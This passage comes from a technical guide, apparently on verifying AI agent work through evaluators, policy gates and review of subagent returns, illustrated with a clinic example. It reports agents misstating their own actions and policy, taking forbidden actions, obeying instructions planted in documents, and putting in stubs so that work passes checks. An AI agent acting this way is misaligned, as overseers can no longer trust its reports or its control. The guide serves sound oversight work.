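where precision is the share of flagged runs that really are false successes. The classifier's precision was 50%, so about 7% of its runs were false successes (0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72). The evaluator's precision was 58%, which gives about 45% (0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13). In a set where 45% of the runs are false successes, even a perfect evaluator that flags a tenth of them catches only 22%. The gap between 72% and 13% therefore comes largely from the test sets.

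AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of good to bad runs, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the fairer comparison, though the reservation about telecom still applies. A trained classifier can pick out which runs a person should read first, using little compute. It isn't accurate enough to be used for accepting or rejecting work, since half the runs it flagged were fine.

### Newer evaluators and evaluators that query the database

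The limit of about 0.65 applies to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the newest of which is more than a year old. The standard instructions told them to return only a one-line verdict, which left the models without built-in reasoning little room to work through a long conversation. Some runs marked as failures may also have been correct, like the $708 answer that τ²-bench wrongly rejected, and the test would count an evaluator as fooled for approving them. Current models might do considerably better on the same test, but the reviewers in BOBA-Bench were right only 53% of the time, even though they were newer and could run the code.

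None of Advani's evaluators could query the database. A single query would have shown whether the airline agent's announcement of a $686 refund was true, and Advani recommends such direct checks wherever a mistake would have serious consequences. Neither Advani nor Mohammadi measured how often an evaluator with database access fails to make the right query. The clinic can measure this with the planted fault that shows a confirmation page but leaves the appointment in the database.

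### Better results on phones and desktop computers

Evaluators have done much better on agents that operate a screen. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 runs by four agents across 68 Android apps. Two to four people labelled each run as a success or a failure. They agreed 88% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers paired each of six evaluation methods with each of five models, and the 30 resulting evaluators were 76% to 91% accurate.

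The best evaluator was a plain prompt that gave Gemini 3 Flash the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots in order. It judged 90.9% of the runs correctly. The published rates imply that it rejected about 4% of the successful runs and passed about 15% of the failed ones.

Evaluators with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. One that used Qwen2.5-VL was 80% accurate, but it passed 40% of the failed runs and rejected 2% of the successful ones. Another that used GPT-5-mini was 78% accurate, but it passed 6% of the failed runs and rejected 36% of the successful ones. The clinic would want an evaluator more like the second for changes to appointments, where missing a failure is worse than making a needless repair.

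*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested evaluators on desktop tasks with about nine subgoals each, most of which depend on earlier ones. The evaluator received the list of subgoals and a screenshot of every step, with the agent's action drawn on it. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, at a cost of about 82 cents per run. A second human agreed with the labels in 95.6% of cases. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reached 91.2% for about 5 cents per run, and Sol without reasoning reached 83.8%.

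Many subgoals were easy to judge, which makes the 94.1% agreement less impressive. Agents completed 65% of the subgoals and never attempted another 23%, so an evaluator that marked every attempted subgoal as complete would have been right about 88% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol made about half as many errors as such an evaluator would. The difficult cases are the remaining 12%, which agents attempted but did not complete, and agreement over all subgoals is a poor measure of how well the evaluator judged them.

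Errors also add up over a task, as they do for SkillForgeBench's evaluator, which has 96% agreement. If errors were random, GPT-5.6 Sol would judge all nine subgoals correctly in just under 60% of tasks.

The desktop evaluator was much worse at recognising when a subgoal was impossible, for instance because a required file was missing. On a scale where perfect agreement is 100, it scored 62 and the second human scored 92. Humans marked 15.3% of the relevant steps as infeasible. GPT-5.6 Sol marked 9.7% without reasoning, and this fell to 5.1% at the highest reasoning setting. So when the clinic's agent reports that it cannot meet a criterion, a person should check the claim before the evaluator overrules it.

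### What explains the difference

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an evaluator, so differences between models can't explain the gap between the phone and customer-service results. On phones, its best balanced accuracy (the average of the share of good runs it passed and the share of bad runs it rejected) was 87%. Balanced accuracy equals AUROC for yes-or-no verdicts, so this result can be compared with its AUROC of 0.64 on customer service. The choice of model does matter within a single task. In MobileJudgeBench, changing the model while keeping the same method changed accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points.

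Better rubrics do not seem to be the main explanation either. Giving Advani's evaluators the full task specification did not help. On phone tasks, a method that first divided the task into subgoals did worse than the plain prompt with all five models. But a model wrote those subgoals, while people corrected the ones in OSWorld-Pro, so a carefully checked rubric may still help.

The evidence the evaluator sees probably explains more. A screenshot shows part of the state left by an action, while a customer-service transcript shows the database only when the agent reads it. With GPT-5-mini, a method that used only the last screen was right 76% of the time, compared with 91% for the plain prompt with up to 48 screenshots, although the instructions also differed. The images also have to be legible. At about the same cost, 16 larger screenshots gave 91% accuracy and 192 tiny ones gave 87%. Even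 good screenshots can mislead an evaluator when the screen looks right but the result violates a condition of the task, such as finding the *nearest* car park.

The choice of bad work to test on may matter just as much. The phone runs include both obvious and subtle failures, and the desktop subgoals include many that nobody attempted. Advani tested evaluators on failures where the agent sounded confident at the end, and BOBA-Bench used only faulty code that the code's author had submitted as finished. No study has varied the evidence, rubric, model and task independently, so nobody knows how much each contributes. The clinic should therefore measure how often its evaluator passes faulty work that an agent has declared finished.

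### When faults are rare

An evaluator's precision, the share of the runs it flags that are faulty, depends on how common faults are. Mohammadi's reply-only evaluator flagged 61% of the faulty runs in its test and 33% of the correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, it would flag about 31 of them at those rates, along with about 314 of the 950 correct runs. Its precision would be 31 / 345, or about 0.09, compared with 0.05 for picking runs at random.

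In general, if π is the share of runs that are faulty, s is the evaluator's recall and f is its false-alarm rate, then

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

In Mohammadi's test set, three quarters of the runs were faulty, and the same evaluator had a precision of 0.85. A test set with many faults is useful for measuring s and f, but the clinic has to calculate precision from the share of faults it expects in real use.

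The step-checking evaluator raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, precision would be only 0.55, compared with the apparent precision of 1. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 370 correct runs without a false alarm.

### Correcting the pass rate

The clinic may also want to know what share of the agent's work is good, and the share that the evaluator passes is a biased estimate of this. Let t be the true share of good work, a the share of good work that the evaluator passes, and b the share of bad work that it passes. The observed pass rate o includes both:

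o = at + b(1 − t).

Subtracting b from both sides gives o − b = t(a − b), and therefore

t = (o − b) / (a − b).

If the evaluator passes 98% of good work and 30% of bad work, an observed pass rate of 90% means that (0.90 − 0.30) / (0.98 − 0.30), or about 88%, of the work is good. Out of 1,000 pieces, about 882 are good and 118 are bad. The evaluator passes about 865 of the good ones and 35 of the bad ones. The correction is small because the 18 good pieces it rejects partly offset the 35 bad ones it passes, but patients would still encounter those 35 bad pieces. If the observed pass rate is 60%, the correction is larger, and about 44% of the work is good.

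The denominator, a − b, is the difference between the evaluator's flag rates on bad and good work, which is what paired discrimination measures on matched runs. If the difference is zero, the pass rate contains no information about quality. If it is small, any error in o, a or b changes the result a lot. A result above 100% or below zero is a sign that the measured rates no longer fit the work.

The estimate of the true rate depends on how accurately a and b were measured. If the 98% for a comes from 100 good runs, a could plausibly lie between 93% and 99%, which alone puts the true rate anywhere from 95% down to 86%. If the 30% for b comes from 50 bad runs, b could lie between 19% and 44%, and the true rate between 90% and 85%. Planted faults that are too easy to catch make b look too low. Mohammadi's step-checking evaluator passed 7 of 13 real failures, or 54%. If b were 54%, the same observed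 pass rate of 90% would mean that only 82% of the work was good.

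## Checking actions against written policy

Suppose the clinic charges a $20 deposit for each booking and lets an agent refund it when patients cancel. The agent refunds a patient who was entitled to her money, and the database is correct afterwards. But the agent never checked when she had cancelled, so it would also have refunded someone who cancelled ten minutes before the appointment. A final-state check passes this run, and an evaluator that reads only the agent's reply can't detect the fault, as with the faults Mohammadi planted. A policy check can detect it by comparing the agent's actions with written rules, and can also stop the payment if it runs beforehand.

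### How often successful runs break the rules

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, running each airline and retail task four times. GPT-5 was also the judge. Given the policy, the expected solution and the transcript, it marked six conditions as met or not met. Four concern procedure: the agent's actions follow the policy, its statements about the policy are true, its claims about its own actions match its tool calls, and it reports data correctly. The other two require the agent to respect the user's stated wishes and answer the user's questions.

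Of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes, between 27% (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral on airline tasks) failed at least one condition. The researchers checked all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and confirmed about 95% of them. Because this check covered only flagged runs, it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and models tend to overlook their own mistakes, so its 27% may be too low.

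Many of the violations were false statements, and only 50 of the 131 flagged runs contained an action against policy. Such actions appeared in roughly 11% of GPT-5's successful airline runs, 15% of Kimi's and 29% of Mistral's.

A false statement can do damage even when the agent changes nothing in the database. In one run, a caller claimed to be a Gold member, and the agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member. It then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the database had not changed, even though the summary could lead the colleague to pay her compensation she wasn't owed.

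*Willful Disobedience* reports an even higher figure. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect τ²-bench score, 48 (83%) contained a procedural violation. But one rule forbids the agent from sending text and calling a tool in the same message, and the agent broke it in 128 of 140 runs. The clinic should count violations separately for each rule, because a total that mixes message formatting with unauthorised refunds is of little use to it.

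### From a refund policy to a program

The clinic's policy might read: "Refund the deposit if the patient cancels at least 24 hours before the appointment. Check this first, and ask the patient to confirm." Someone can turn this policy into a check in six steps.

1. Extract the rules. The text contains three: the patient cancelled in time, the agent looks up the appointment before paying, and the patient confirms. It also implies that the refund equals the deposit and that the clinic pays it only once.
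2. Name the facts that each rule needs, such as the time of the cancellation and the amount of the deposit.
3. Choose a source for each fact.
4. Write the condition.
5. Test it on permitted and forbidden cases.
6. Return a reason with every block.

Step 3 matters most when the agent is mistaken. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a checker that takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's statements, so it ignores the agent's claim that a patient is eligible.

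A user's messages show what the user wants, but they are poor evidence of what is in the database. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) includes an airline task in which the customer gives a false time to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents solved the task in all 16 attempts when a program checked each cancellation against the database, and at most once in 16 without the program.

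For the clinic, the condition could look like this:

```python
def check_refund(call, db, log):
    visit = db.appointment(call.appointment_id)
    if not log.looked_up(call.appointment_id):
        return "Blocked: look up the appointment first."
    if visit.cancelled_at is None:
        return "Blocked: the appointment has not been cancelled."
    if visit.starts_at - visit.cancelled_at < timedelta(hours=24):
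        return "Blocked: cancelled less than 24 hours ahead."
    if visit.refunded or call.amount != visit.deposit:
        return "Blocked: already refunded, or wrong amount."
    if not log.unused_confirmation(call):
        return "Blocked: ask the patient to confirm this refund."
    return "Allowed"
```

The program reaches "Allowed" only after it has found every fact it needs. A program that only blocked refunds for late cancellations would let a refund through whenever the cancellation time was missing. Someone also has to decide what happens if the program crashes, for example because the database does not respond. Reddy and colleagues let the call through after a crash so that a bug in the check would not block good work, but blocking is safer for payments.

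The test cases should include the limits of each rule and the situations in which the agent or the patient is wrong:

| Case | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Cancelled three days ahead, looked up, confirmed | Allow |
| Cancelled exactly 24 hours ahead, looked up, confirmed | Allow |
| Cancelled 23 hours and 50 minutes ahead | Block |
| Patient says she cancelled yesterday; database shows an hour ago, for an appointment this afternoon | Block |
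| Agent states that the patient is eligible but never looked up the appointment | Block |
| Second refund on the same confirmation | Block |
| Agent looks up an appointment before the patient has confirmed anything | Allow |

The last case tests whether the rules block the lookup that they also require. A model made this mistake when translating a real policy, as described below.

When a check blocks an action, the agent receives a message with the reason and what to do next, such as looking up the appointment. Reddy and colleagues note that part of the benefit they measured may come from these messages rather than from the blocks, since they did not test the two separately. An agent may fail to use the message. In one of their tasks, the agent kept hitting the same block and failed all five attempts.

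### Rules about a single call and rules about order

The program can check whether a patient cancelled in time using only the proposed refund and the database, but it needs a record of the agent's earlier calls to check whether the agent looked up the appointment first.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. AI agents extracted and labelled 2,116 statements, and people reviewed a sample of 100. Of the 1,361 statements that told an agent what to do or avoid, 29% could be checked from a single event, such as one command, and 38% required reading a file's contents. Another 16% depended on the order of events or on where data came from, and 81% of the projects had at least one statement of this kind. The remaining 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style.

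"Run the tests before committing" is a typical rule about order. A commit saves a version of the code in the project's history. A program can enforce the rule by tracking only whether the current code has passed its tests. A passing test run sets this value to true, any later edit sets it back to false, and the program allows a commit only while it is true. Without the reset, the agent could run the tests, change the code, and commit untested code.

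The program also needs the command that runs the tests, which the rule doesn't specify. Zheng and colleagues found that 95% of the rules about order or data flow similarly relied on information from the project or the current task.

### Gates that people write by hand

Reddy and colleagues call a program like `check_refund` a gate. It decides on a single call, whereas a quality gate decides whether a whole piece of work goes forward. They wrote four gates for the airline tasks in τ²-bench. The tools in those tasks carry out any well-formed call, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking without getting an error. In 78% of their GPT-4o mini agent's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported a problem.

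The share of tasks that the agent solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26% with the gates. Nearly all the improvement came from the gate on cancellations. It blocked 161 calls, none of which are in the benchmark's reference solution. A gate on baggage charges blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them are in the reference solution.

In a test with five gates, removing any gate except the one on cancellations raised the success rate, so a plausible rule can do more harm than good. The clinic should log every block and have someone review a sample of each rule's blocks, because gains from a good rule could offset the harm from a bad one in the overall success rate.

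### Letting a model translate the policy

Writing gates by hand is slow when the policy is long. Yu and colleagues had a small model, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, propose rules for each clause. The model had to choose from a list of conditions a person prepared. Ordinary code then checked the proposals, repaired or discarded the faulty ones, and enforced the remaining rules without calling a model during the run.

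Structural faults made 29 of the 79 proposals for the airline policy unworkable, and 7 of the 53 for the retail policy. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past it. An airline rule required the customer's approval even for checking a flight's status.

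Without the structural checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules were unusable. A larger commercial model made some of the same kinds of mistakes, so the checks are still needed even with a better translator.

A rule can also be well formed and mean the wrong thing. One telecom clause instructs the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model's version forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the policy allows them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recorded runs in which nothing had been blocked. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

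The clinic can do the same with its own old runs by counting how many calls each rule would have blocked in runs that turned out well. A high count suggests that the rule blocks calls it should allow, but doesn't prove it, because a successful run may still contain violations.

Comparing two sets of rules can miss a mistake that both contain. Yu and colleagues checked the compiled rules against rules that people had written separately. On the airline tasks, the human-written rules agreed with all 228 blocks in a replay. But both sets blocked every change to a basic-economy booking, although the policy allows cabin upgrades. The researchers found the mistake by having a judge model read the full policy.

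### Rules over the history of a run

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, with links to the earlier events it may depend on. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. The clinic's rule about looking up appointments could be a single line:

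```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a, visit), not LookedUp(visit).
```

This blocks action `a` if it is a refund for a visit that the agent has not looked up.

The links allow rules about where data came from. One of FORGE's rules blocks an email that goes outside the organisation and depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file. The rule also covers indirect dependence, for example through a summary of the file, because Datalog can follow the links back through any number of steps. FORGE assumes that a message depends on everything in the model's context when the model wrote it. FORGE is therefore unlikely to miss a leak, but it may block some harmless emails.

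FORGE can also use a model to translate a written policy into Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the text has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. The clinic can do this with a two-column list of requirements and rules, in which any empty cell needs an explanation.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, generate a new policy for each request, using only the request and the descriptions of the tools. The agent has read nothing at that point, so text in an email or on a web page can't influence the policy. The policy is a pattern of permitted calls:

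```
look_up_appointment . refund_deposit
```

Sapien converts the pattern into an automaton, a set of states in which each permitted call leads from one state to the next. If h is the sequence of calls so far, a is the proposed call and L is the set of permitted sequences, then Sapien allows a only if

h followed by a is the beginning of some sequence in L.

The policy therefore blocks a refund at the start of the run and allows it after the lookup. It can also store the result of a call and use it in a later condition, so that the refund must equal the deposit the lookup returned.

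Policies written for one request can be much stricter than permanent ones. An assistant asked to summarise the inbox doesn't need permission to send money, although a later request may require it. But nobody reviews these policies before they take effect, and a vague request leads to a permissive policy.

### Enforcement in the operating system

The mechanisms described so far inspect the agent's tool calls. But a coding agent can write a script that runs the tests and makes a commit, then run the script with a single call. A check on tool calls covers only the command that starts the script.

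ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues' system, watches the operating system instead, where the commit appears as a separate program. The agent reads the project's instructions and turns them into rules such as `kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0`. The agent can add rules for itself but can't weaken those that a person or a higher-ranking agent loaded before it started. When ActPlane blocks an action, it returns an explanation, whereas ordinary operating-system restrictions return only an error code.

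However, an operating system can detect that a program wrote to the clinic's database file, but not that the change was a refund to the wrong patient. ActPlane also doesn't check the contents of files. It suits rules about commands, files and network connections, while refunds need a check that can interpret the clinic's data.

### Comparing the results

The five systems were tested with different models and on different kinds of violation, so the table does not rank them.

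| Mechanism | Tested on | Violations or attacks stopped | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written gates (Reddy and colleagues) | τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o mini | Best gate: 161 blocks, all of them correct | Success rises from 29.6% to 42.0%; worst gate wrong in 40 of 42 blocks |
| Compiled rules (Yu and colleagues) | τ²-bench, Gemma 4 | Violations among calls that change data fall from 66.3% to 2.6% (airline) and from 30.8% to 6.9% (retail) | Success goes from 39.2% to 47.6% (airline) and from 52.4% to 50.2% (retail) |
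| Datalog over an event record (Palumbo and colleagues) | τ²-bench, three larger models | All 5 data thefts stopped in a separate small test | Success goes from 74.7% to 81.5% (airline) and from 86.3% to 87.4% (retail) |
| Automata (Tiffany and colleagues) | AgentDojo and Toolathlon, four models | Policies rule out 93–95% and 62–85% of attacks | Success within a few percent of the unrestricted agent |
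| Operating system (Zheng and colleagues) | Coding rules; 361 personal-assistant tasks | 2.0–3.2 times as many violations resolved as with four alternatives; 74% of unsafe behaviours prevented | Agent runs take 1.9% longer |

AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants text in emails and documents to try to make the agent act against the user. Toolathlon consists of long tasks with many tools. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the agent completely, and counted an attack as ruled out only if the policy blocked every sequence of calls that would carry it out.

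Across the three studies on τ²-bench, blocking forbidden calls raised airline success by 7 to 12 percentage points but did little for retail. When Reddy and colleagues tried gates on eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. They explain that the retail tools already reject many forbidden calls, so a gate repeats the tool's own check. If the clinic controls its refund tool, it can build the 24-hour rule into the tool.

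Success rates also understate what a policy check does. Most of the retail violations that Yu and colleagues blocked were changes made without the customer's confirmation, and such changes can still leave the database exactly as the task requires. Without the rules, 52 of the 239 successful retail runs contained a violation, compared with 11 of 229 with them. On the airline tasks, violations fell with the rules in place, and the agent completed more tasks while making fewer changes (116, compared with 353 without the rules).

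Policy checks reduce task completion most when legitimate work resembles what the policy forbids. For AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Yu and colleagues used rules that block messages to people, channels and web addresses the user had not named. The rules stopped every attack, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because many of these tasks require the agent to find names or addresses in material it reads. Palumbo and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they added FORGE to a simple defence on AgentDojo. Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but task completion also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

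### Where written rules run out

Some clauses have more than one reasonable reading. Airline agents in τ²-bench must get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. In Yu and colleagues' study, 66.3% of the unrestricted agent's changes were violations if every change needs its own "yes", but 36.8% were if one "yes" can cover several changes announced together. No program can decide which reading the airline intended. The clinic should settle such questions before anyone writes the check, and clarify the policy text so that the agent and the check follow the same reading.

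Rules can also conflict, as when the clinic promises refunds for timely cancellations but forbids refunds while a payment dispute is open. In FORGE, a rule that blocks an action always overrides one that allows it. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's agent CUGA, which ranks its approval rules by priority and uses a language model to choose among written restrictions when several match a request. Yu and colleagues' system detects when two rules require contradictory conditions for the same tool, and then applies neither to that tool. This avoids a deadlock but leaves the tool without the protection of either rule, so a person should resolve the conflict before the rules take effect.

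If two rules each require the other's step to happen first, all work will stop. Yu and colleagues note that their checks can't detect this because they examine one rule at a time. At least one test case should therefore go through the whole procedure, from the first lookup to the payment.

A check also depends on facts that somebody has recorded. If the policy allows late refunds when the doctor agrees, and the doctor agrees by phone, the database has no record of the agreement. The clinic can give the doctor a box to tick, or have the agent wait for a person's approval before it pays the refund. CUGA waits for a person's approval before it uses sensitive tools.

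Harm can also come from a sequence of actions that are each allowed. The clinic's agent may export the appointment list for a backup, and it may email a supplier, but it must not email the appointment list to the supplier. It may refund $20 without approval, but someone should check if it makes thirty such refunds in an hour. FORGE's links between events can catch the email, and a running total can catch the refunds. Both checks work only if someone foresaw the combination.

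Yu and colleagues found a gap of this kind in their banking rules, which allowed payments to anyone the customer had paid before but did not require that the customer had requested the payment. In 8 of 288 runs with planted instructions, the agent paid a previous recipient without such a request. To catch combinations of steps that nobody has foreseen, someone has to read the whole trajectory and check whether the steps serve the request. An evaluator can read each run first and pass suspicious ones to a person.

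### When an evaluator has to interpret a clause

Suppose the clinic also refunds late cancellations "in a medical emergency". A program can check that the patient gave a reason, but deciding whether a child's fever counts takes judgment. An evaluator is useful for clauses like this, where the decision depends on what the words mean and the clinic can give examples of cases that qualify and cases that don't.

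The evaluator should get as narrow a question as possible. Sapien can send a model a yes-or-no question about specific values and use the answer as one condition among others. At the clinic, the evaluator would receive the patient's reason and the clause with its examples, and return "yes", "no" or "unclear". The program would still check the deposit, the earlier refunds and the confirmation, and send unclear cases to the receptionist.

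Giving the evaluator the whole policy and the whole conversation can lead to mistakes on questions that a program can answer. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 159 calls that their hand-written rules had also assessed, and the two disagreed on 77. In 43 cases, the disagreement was about how to interpret a clause. In 30, the transcript showed that Claude had the facts wrong, and in four of these it said that a booking made 23 hours earlier was too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. The hand-written rules had missed a violation in three cases, and one case was unresolved.

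An evaluator that reads the conversation before every change also slows the agent down. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, task success was about the same with this evaluator as with the compiled rules, but runs took 74% longer. When the evaluator was a small local model, agents completed fewer tasks reliably. The clinic would therefore call its evaluator only when a late cancellation comes with a reason, and use the program to decide every other refund.

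## Reviewing what subagents hand back

A policy check can stop a subagent from emailing real patients during a test, but it can't show that the reminder emails work. Suppose the clinic's main agent gives the reminders to a subagent, which makes 150 tool calls and returns two sentences: "Reminder emails are implemented. All tests pass." The main agent has only this claim, without the test output or any sign of failures the subagent may have seen and decided to ignore.

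Some of this loss is intended. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Cursor engineer Lin suspects that large groups of agents benefit more from small contexts than from working in parallel, because a planner that never reads low-level detail can keep the whole goal in view. The main agent would lose that advantage if every subagent returned its full trajectory. Subagents therefore need to return short reports that point to evidence stored elsewhere.

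A weak claim passed on without evidence can later turn into a confident result. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that settled on a confident probability although no later stage had checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

### A return that can be checked

The reminder subagent's task was to email each patient one reminder, 24 hours before the appointment. Its two-sentence return may be true, but nobody can check it without starting again. A better return for the same subtask could look like this:

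```json
{
  "result": "branch reminders, commit 4e1c9a, started from 90b27d",
  "claims": [
    {"claim": "A patient with an appointment tomorrow gets one email",
     "evidence": "test_one_email, output in run-12.txt"},
    {"claim": "Running the job twice sends no second email",
     "evidence": "test_no_repeat, output in run-12.txt"}
  ],
  "tests_run": {"command": "pytest", "passed": 61, "failed": 0,
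                "skipped": 2, "output": "run-12.txt"},
  "assumptions": ["Every row in the appointments table will take place"],
  "not_done": ["Did not try the clinic's real mail server; 2 tests need it"]
}
```

The commit number identifies the exact code, so anyone can run it. Skipped tests have their own count because they aren't passes. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* says that workers in Cursor's system report what they did, along with their concerns, findings and deviations from the task. The last two fields here serve the same purpose.

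An entry under `not_done` is harder to lose than a comment in the code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. One translated file contained a placeholder value of 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real one. The placeholder remained after the port and cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects hit.

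A program can check the form of a return before any model reads it. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed checks at each handoff, including that all required fields are present and that the things named in one handoff match those in the next. Such a program would reject the two-sentence return, but it can't tell whether `run-12.txt` is genuine, since the subagent could have written the file itself.

Evidence is stronger when it comes from a system the subagent doesn't control. For example, Cursor's background agents can propose a change and wait for the project's build server to test it (Meiklejohn, 2026, *Caucus V1*). The main agent can then look up the result on the server. Osmani says that people auditing a long run also need such records, because otherwise they have to scroll through logs and will miss what matters.

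### Reviewing the return

1. Compare the result and the list of changed files with the subtask. Look for work that is missing and for work that nobody requested.
2. Pick the claim that would do the most harm if it were false, and rerun its evidence on a clean copy of the commit. For the reminders, this might be the claim that nobody gets two emails.
3. Run the hidden tests for the subtask and all the earlier tests.
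4. Compare the assumptions with those in the other returns. Look for tables, settings and names that several subagents used.
5. Merge the returns one at a time. After each merge, run the whole suite and at least one test that passes through several features.
6. Accept the return and put its `not_done` entries on the task list, or send it back with the name of the failing test, which helps agents repair their work.

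In step 1, the purpose of the subtask matters as much as its wording. When Sumner asked for all of Bun's packages to compile, agents put stubs, or empty stand-ins, in place of functions that had errors. An agent could then have truthfully reported that its package compiled. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and agents stopped writing stubs within a few hours.

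A main agent can also fail to use good work from its subagents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "delegation without integration" as a failure and relates it to ignoring another agent's input. At the end of the project, the main agent should check that the merged code includes all the subagent work it accepted.

Merging subagents' changes one at a time works for a dozen features, but not for hundreds of workers. Cursor tried sending all work through a single integrating agent and removed it because it became a bottleneck. A larger project can merge changes in batches. If a batch of 16 breaks the test suite and one change is at fault, testing half of the remaining changes each time finds it in four more runs. This method fails if each change passes the tests on its own and the fault comes from combining them.

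### Two correct returns that conflict

Git catches some conflicts by itself. The documentation of Bernstein, a command-line program that several agents extended in parallel, describes two agents that each registered a new command at the same place in the same file. Both edits were correct, but Git couldn't merge them automatically. The developer resolved the conflict in less than two minutes by keeping both.

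Conflicts of meaning are more dangerous because Git merges them without warning. At the clinic, the cancellation subagent keeps cancelled appointments in the table and changes their status. The reminder subagent started from an older version of the site, in which every row was an active appointment.

```sql
-- Cancellation subagent
UPDATE appointments SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 417;

-- Reminder subagent
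SELECT email FROM appointments WHERE date = :tomorrow;
```

Each subagent's code passes its own tests, and the changes are in different files, but the merged site sends reminders for cancelled appointments. Comparing the returns would expose the fault, because the reminder subagent's return contains an assumption that contradicts what the cancellation subagent did. So would a test on the merged site that cancels an appointment two days away, moves the clock forward by a day, runs the reminder job, and checks that no email is sent. Neither subagent had the code needed to run this test.

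A set of n returns has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the clinic's twelve features have 66. Nobody will write a test for every pair, so the clinic should start with pairs of features that share a table or setting.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new one. If the kernel failed, the program switched some of the files compiled with the new compiler back to GCC and tried again. This narrowed down which files exposed bugs, so agents could work on bugs in different files.

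Some pairs of files still failed together even though each file worked on its own. Finding these pairs required delta debugging, which removes part of a failing combination, checks whether the failure remains, and repeats until nothing more can be removed without making the failure disappear.

It is easier to prevent conflicts between subagents' work when dividing up the task than to resolve them later. Lin describes a "split-brain" design, in which two planners build the same concept in different ways. Cursor now tells planners not to leave the same design question to two subtasks, and agents record decisions in shared documents. When edits conflict, a neutral agent merges them, because workers tended to overwrite the other worker's change or abandon their own.

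In a comparison using Grok 4.5, Cursor's old harness accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it in its second hour. The new harness had fewer than a thousand in four hours. Cursor changed many things between the versions, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped most. The clinic's main agent could have avoided its conflict by stating in both subtasks how the database represents a cancelled appointment.

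### Where systems of several agents fail

Many recent papers use MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts 1,642 trajectories from seven agent frameworks into 14 types of failure. The types fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. *The Ineliminable Anchor* matches these groups with checks on the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs, and the criteria for completion.

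The shares of the three groups are less certain. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 41.77% for specification, 36.94% for misalignment and 21.30% for verification, but these figures come from an analysis of just over 200 trajectories. *Maat* warns that later revisions of MAST changed the frequencies.

The mix of failures also depends on the system. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the classification to its own agents and attributed 15.7% of failures to repeated steps and 11.8% to disobeying the task, but only 1.9% to ignoring another agent's input. The clinic should count its own failures before deciding which check to improve.

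Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not remove these failures, because a badly organised group of capable agents can still fail. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this conclusion, which is based on frameworks from 2025. Cursor's newer experiments support the conclusion to some extent. Lin gave the old and new harnesses the same task, models and amount of time, and the new harness scored higher with every combination of models. After four hours, runs with the new harness passed 73–85% of a hidden test suite, compared with 11–77% for the old one.

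### Finding the agent and step responsible

When a merged project fails, the builder wants to know which agent went wrong and at which step. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) formulated it as a task for models and introduced the Who&When benchmark.

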